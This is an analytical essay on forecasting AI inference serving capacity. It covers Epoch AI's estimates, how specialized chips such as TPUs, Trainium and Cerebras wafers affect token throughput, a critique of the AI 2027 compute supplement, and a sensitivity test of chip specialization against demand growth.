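A projection of serving capacity converts a number of chips into tokens per second. Some projections include specialized chips, either in the chip count or in the assumed output per chip, and others leave them out. Adding a bonus for specialized chips can therefore correct a projection that omits them, but it can double-count them in one that already includes them.

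### Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity

To estimate the world's serving capacity, Epoch AI first calculated how many tokens one GB200 rack produces when running Kimi K2.6. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, containing 3.4 million GPUs in all. Epoch AI assumes that all of these racks serve Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

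| Tokens per request, input and output | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

These two GPU models made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The rest included older Nvidia GPUs, AMD's GPUs, and all of Google's and Amazon's chips.

The Blackwell racks account for about 8.5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold. Google's and Amazon's chips account for about a quarter of the total, or 5 million. If they produced as many tokens per H100-equivalent as the racks, they would add about 12 billion tokens per second to the first row. The true figure is probably lower, because none of these chips runs faster with FP4 and many of the older ones have little memory.

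Epoch AI's total also needs a downward correction, since it counts every rack as installed and serving. At the Blackwell rate, all 20 million H100-equivalents would produce 47 billion tokens per second. But only 12 to 16 million were running, and perhaps half of those served models, which leaves 14 to 19 billion. So 20 billion is a fair estimate of what the world could serve at the time with short prompts and a model of Kimi's size. This is partly luck, because the estimate leaves out both some chips and the training work, and these omissions roughly offset each other.

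#### The growth rate

Epoch AI projects that serving capacity will grow 3.4 times a year through 2032. The arithmetic speed of the installed chips had been growing at that rate, and their memory bandwidth at 4.1 times a year. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast capacity can grow. Bandwidth growth could let capacity grow faster for a while, especially for long prompts, but Epoch AI found little difference when it modeled short and long requests separately.

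The growth rate probably includes specialized chips, even though the starting total doesn't. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives almost the same rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022, for chips from all the major designers.

Growth in arithmetic capacity has since slowed. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that quarterly chip sales have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because each year's sales would make up 60% of everything sold to date. The stock's growth is already close to that rate. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

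From 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, serving capacity would reach about 9 trillion by the end of 2030 if it grew by a factor of 3.4 each year, or 2 trillion if it grew by a factor of 2.5. Both figures assume that supplies of wafers, memory and electricity keep up, which is far from certain.

### Counting a TPU twice

If a forecaster starts with 100 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's sales data, that total already includes specialized chips. Google and Amazon supplied 27% of new computing power at the end of 2025, so their chips could account for about 27 million of it. Adding another 27 million for TPUs and Trainium would count those chips twice.

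A subtler error is to keep the total but multiply the specialized chips' part of it by the wrong advantage. Applying Ironwood's 50% lead over the B200 in tokens per dollar to 27 million H100-equivalents would raise the estimate of world capacity by 13.5%. But that lead came almost entirely from Ironwood's lower price, and chips already counted in the total don't produce more tokens because they were cheaper to buy.

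The right adjustment is tokens per H100-equivalent. An Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s and a B300 as about 2.5, so the results of September's test work out as follows:

| | Ironwood | B300 | Ironwood's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per H100-equivalent, at 20 tokens/s per user | 4,070 | 3,570 | +14% |
| Tokens/s per H100-equivalent, at 100 tokens/s per user | 810 | 910 | −11% |

Even if the result held for every TPU and Trainium chip, adjusting for it would change the total by only −3% to +4%. The test used FP8, and the B300 would do better with FP4. A projection based on H100-equivalents therefore needs hardly any upward adjustment for specialization in chips that have HBM.

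### The Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they are a particularly poor guide to SRAM chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts one Cerebras WSE-3 as 5,800 H100s by memory bandwidth. The same chip is equivalent to about eight H100s by dense 16-bit arithmetic and about half of one by memory capacity. None of these figures measures how many tokens the wafer will serve.

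*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November, introduces the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that Epoch AI introduced the index because inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests.

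The growth rate depends considerably on how capacity is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with Epoch AI's sales data and finds that capacity for agentic work grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The average H100-equivalent could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

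#### Which chips account for the difference

Li attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips. A shift from GPUs to specialized chips couldn't have caused it. Google's and Amazon's joint share of sales rose from 22% in 2024 to 27% at the end of 2025. If their chips did 1.5 times as much agentic work per H100-equivalent as GPUs, that shift would have raised the average by 2%. Even if GPUs had contributed nothing, the average could have risen by at most 23% (27 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.23).

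The improvement must have come mostly from each company's newer generations of chips. Nvidia's customers moved from servers with eight linked GPUs to racks with 72, and a B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but only 2.5 times the computing power. Google made a similar change with Ironwood, which has six times the memory of the TPU v6e but only about 2.5 times the computing power. Specialized chips probably contributed to the faster growth, but they did so by becoming more like GPUs in this respect.

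The 4.6-fold growth figure excludes Cerebras's and Groq's chips because Epoch AI's sales data doesn't cover them. The omission makes little difference for now. However, Epoch AI estimates chip numbers partly from company revenue, and Nvidia's revenue now includes LPUs, so later estimates could count some LPU sales as GPUs if analysts don't separate the two products.

The rate of 4.6 isn't safe to use in a long projection. Li expects the pace to slow, and some of the changes behind it are hard to repeat. For example, a company that has already replaced its eight-GPU servers with 72-GPU racks can't get the same gain again next year. The index already accounts for the memory and links of TPUs and Trainium, so a projection that uses it and adds a bonus for their suitability for inference would count those features twice.

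### AI 2027's compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean's supplement projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents.

The chip forecast has been close so far, though slightly low. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million. Dean expected 40 million by the end of 2026, but the count would reach about 50 million if it grew 2.5 times that year.

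Dean calculates each year's production by multiplying the total area of the chips by their arithmetic speed per unit of area, measured relative to the H100. If the historical trend continued, the average chip made in 2027 would be 2.2 times as fast per unit of area as an H100. Dean raises this to 2.4, mostly because of a wave of specialized inference chips that leading companies design with the help of AI. This increases the output from 25 million H100-sized chips from 55 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. Specialization therefore adds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the stock at the end of 2027.

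#### The chip in the forecast

Specialized chips matter much more in Dean's estimate of how many AI researchers the leading company can run. Dean projects that by the end of 2027, the company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. These copies will use 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on specialized inference chips.

The calculation assumes an in-house chip design on a 3-nanometer process, with 60 times the area of an H100 and 100 times its arithmetic speed. Its 360 stacks of HBM4e sit directly on top of the processor and provide 720 TB/s of bandwidth. This design is very different from Cerebras's and Groq's chips. Dean also lists a future Cerebras wafer with 72 GB of SRAM, but doesn't use it in the calculation.

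The in-house chip has twice as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, but the Rubin GPU in the same forecast is a more useful comparison. Dean expects that GPU to have six times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and, in its Ultra version, 5.3 times the bandwidth. The in-house chip therefore has about 2.3 times as much bandwidth per H100-equivalent as the Rubin GPU, and in a calculation based on bandwidth it produces about 2.3 times as many tokens.

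OpenAI's Jalapeño, another in-house inference chip with HBM, is the closest real design, so Dean was right about the type of chip. But most of its production may not come until the end of 2027, too late for the scenario.

Memory is the weakest part of the design. Dean gives the chip 17.8 TB of HBM, but a footnote describes 360 stacks of 24 GB each, which makes only 8.6 TB. Stacks of 49 GB would give the larger figure, so the footnote is probably wrong. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB in FP4, and Dean reserves another 1.8 TB. If the footnote is right, the chip would have 1.8 TB left for KV caches instead of 11 TB, and the number of copies on each chip would fall from 440 to about 70.

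The chip has 17.8 TB of HBM and provides 40 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte, about as much as a B200 and about half as much as Rubin. It gets more tokens from each unit of arithmetic by using more memory, which was a reasonable choice in April 2025 but looks worse now that HBM is scarce. Dean estimates a manufacturing cost of about $400,000, most of it for memory. At TrendForce's forecast price for 2027, $3.70 per gigabit, the memory alone would cost about $527,000.

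### The number of AI copies and their speed

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. The total is

tokens per second = number of copies × tokens per second for each copy

Dean calculates two extremes for a group of 1,000 inference chips running the 10-trillion-parameter model. With one model on each chip, 440 copies share the weights. Each step reads 5 TB of weights and 11 TB of caches, so at 720 TB/s each copy produces 45 tokens per second. At the other extreme, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies, so they read far less cache and have ten times the bandwidth. The middle row below applies the same formula to four chips per model.

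| Chips per model | Copies per model | Copies in total | Tokens/s per copy | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

From the first row to the middle row, each copy becomes five times as fast and the total falls by only 13%, because the batch is still large enough to keep each copy's share of the weight reading small. In the last row, copies share almost none of the weight reading, so the speed of each rises another sixfold and the total falls by more than 90%.

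The middle row also fits Dean's projection for early 2027 of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. These ideal figures count only memory traffic, so high speed will reduce the total by more than the table suggests, unless a new chip also removes most of the fixed overhead in each step.

#### Two figures for the end of 2027

The headline projection of a million copies at 50 times human speed doesn't match the detailed table in the same document. Dean takes 50 times human speed to be 500 words per second. At three quarters of a word per token, a million copies would produce 667 million tokens per second. The table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each, which is 258 million tokens per second in total.

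The table gives quarterly averages, so the total at the end of December would be somewhat higher. But the previous quarter's average was 180 million, and growth at that pace would leave the total far below 667 million at the end of the year. The table is more reliable because it comes with the derivation. By Dean's conversion, its speed is about 32 times that of human thinking.

Specialized chips supply a large part of that output. If the company used the forecast's Rubin GPUs for the same 6% of its computing power, it would have about 44% as much bandwidth and could produce roughly 114 million tokens per second. It could run 600,000 copies at 190 tokens per second, or about 265,000 at the original speed. But the specialized chips increase the company's overall capacity by only about 8%, because they produce 2.3 times as much as the GPUs would from just 6% of its computing power.

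#### What SRAM chips change

SRAM chips are optimized for speed even more than Dean's inference chip is. In the earlier Kimi K2.6 example, a GB200 rack can run about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second each, for a total of about 400,000 tokens per second. Twelve Cerebras wafers can run 100 copies at 981 tokens per second each, for a total of about 98,000.

Suppose a task requires generating a million tokens in sequence. A copy on the GPU rack takes almost eight hours, compared with 17 minutes on the wafers. In those eight hours, the rack finishes 11,400 tasks and the wafers about 2,800. The rack is better for searching a large set of documents, where thousands of copies can work independently, while the wafers are better for a chain of experiments that each depend on the previous result.

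A projection of total tokens therefore misses most of what SRAM chips offer, and a projection of the number of agents can miss all of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. At 35 tokens per second each, they would need 70 billion tokens per second, and at 981 they would need almost 2 trillion. So a count of agents is of little use for estimating capacity unless it specifies their speed and model size.

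Dean expects the preference to shift toward speed in 2028, because extra copies of an already very capable model add less and less. If that happens, AI companies may choose hardware that produces fewer tokens in total, so projected tokens could fall without a drop in the amount of useful work done.

### A sensitivity test

The effect of specialized chips on total tokens depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of the scarce input that goes into specialized chips, and let *r* be the tokens they produce per unit of that input, relative to the GPUs that would otherwise have used it. The GPUs' part of the fleet contributes 1 − *s* and the specialized part contributes *s* × *r*, so compared with a fleet made up only of GPUs,

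capacity = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r* = 1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

| Relative yield *r* | *s* = 27% | *s* = 35% | *s* = 50% | Gain from 35% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | −3% |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 18% |

The 27% column uses Google's and Amazon's share of computing power sold at the end of 2025. Their share of HBM or electricity may differ, and the right one to use is always their share of whichever input is scarce.

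Dividing the logarithm of the capacity multiple by the logarithm of the annual growth factor expresses each gain in years of growth. If half the fleet has a yield of 1.5, capacity is 25% higher, which equals about two months of growth at 3.4 times a year or three months at 2.5 times. If that half has a yield of 3, capacity doubles, which equals about seven months of growth at the faster rate or nine at the slower one.

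Those figures compare the fleet with one that has no specialized chips, which hasn't existed since Google began using TPUs. For a projection that starts from today's fleet, only the change in specialized chips' share matters. An increase from 35% to 50% at a yield of 1.5 adds 6% to serving capacity, which is less than three weeks of growth at 3.4 times a year. If the increase took four years, it would raise annual growth from 3.4 times to about 3.45 times.

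#### Choosing a value for *r*

The yield depends on which input is scarce and which GPU is used for comparison. New results for Amazon's Trainium3 show that it can vary widely even for one pair of chips. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on GLM-5.2 and 5.3 in FP4, in which Trainium3 led by 4% but the GB300 produced its first token sooner. The article also gives a total cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, evidently per hour.

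A GB300 costs about $2.36 an hour, and a Trainium3 costs 44% as much. If the 4% lead is also per dollar, each Trainium3 produced about 46% as many tokens as a GB300. At its best point, Trainium3 produced 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar. If that comparison is also with the GB300, the two chips produced about the same number of tokens each. Trainium3 has half as much HBM, so on these assumptions it produced about 0.9 to 2.0 times as many tokens per gigabyte as the GB300.

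At the top of that range, Trainium3 matched the GB300's output despite having only 61% of its memory bandwidth, so the result can't be due to price alone. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) likewise credits the chip's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain. It describes Trainium3 and Google's TPUs as close to the GB300 on cost per token, and sometimes better.

The table collects the estimates for chips with HBM.

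| Scarce input | Comparison | Relative yield *r* |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Ironwood and B300, both in FP8 | 1.2–1.6 |
| HBM | Ironwood and B200, both in FP8 | 0.9–1.05 |
| HBM | Trainium3 and GB300, in FP4 | 0.9–2.0 |
| HBM | Ironwood and Rubin, by memory bandwidth | 0.5–0.8 |
| Electricity | Specialized chip and GPU of the same generation, ordinary speeds | 1–2 |
| Money | Ironwood and B200, both in FP8 | 1.2–1.5 |
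| Money | Ironwood and Blackwell or MI355X GPUs on GLM-5.2, all in FP8 | 1.2–2.7 |

The last row comes from Shan and colleagues and covers speeds from 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's GPUs beat Ironwood on the same model in FP4, so the yield in that case is below 1 for anyone who accepts FP4's lower accuracy.

A yield of 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable for the whole fleet, as long as specialized chips keep pace with new GPUs. A yield of 3 would require most customers to want speeds that GPUs can barely reach. At those speeds, the yield also depends heavily on which GPU generation is the baseline. If Rubin had the 30-fold lead over the GB300 that Koparkar reports, a chip that produced three times as much per megawatt as the GB300 would produce only a tenth as much as Rubin.

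The projected growth rate already includes the improvement from each GPU generation to the next, so a forecaster should compare specialized chips with GPUs of the same year. Comparing a 2028 TPU with a 2025 GPU would count three years of general progress as a gain from specialization.

#### Chips that don't need the scarce input

The formula doesn't work for a chip that uses none of the scarce input, because *r* would be infinite and *s* would be zero. Instead, the chip's output is added to total capacity. By the earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6, OpenAI's whole order of Cerebras systems would match at least 44,000 GPUs, and 460,000 at the theoretical maximum. That is 1.3% to 14% of the GPUs in Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI will receive the systems over several years while the rest of the fleet grows, so the eventual share will be much smaller.

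#### Against the growth in demand

Epoch AI estimated supply to find out whether demand would outgrow it. The evidence on demand is rough. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services, probably including input tokens, and the research firm Exponential View's total for all providers works out to about 5 billion per second. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year.

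Coding alone could require a large share of the supply. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all daily users consumed as much as employees at Meta, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what Epoch AI's Blackwell racks could produce with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

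If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year. With 25% more capacity, a fleet would run short about two and a half months later, and with twice the capacity, less than eight months later. These demand figures mix models of very different sizes, and some of the growth comes from small models that need far less hardware than Kimi. Moving routine requests to a model a third of the size could free more of a company's capacity than replacing half its GPUs with specialized chips.
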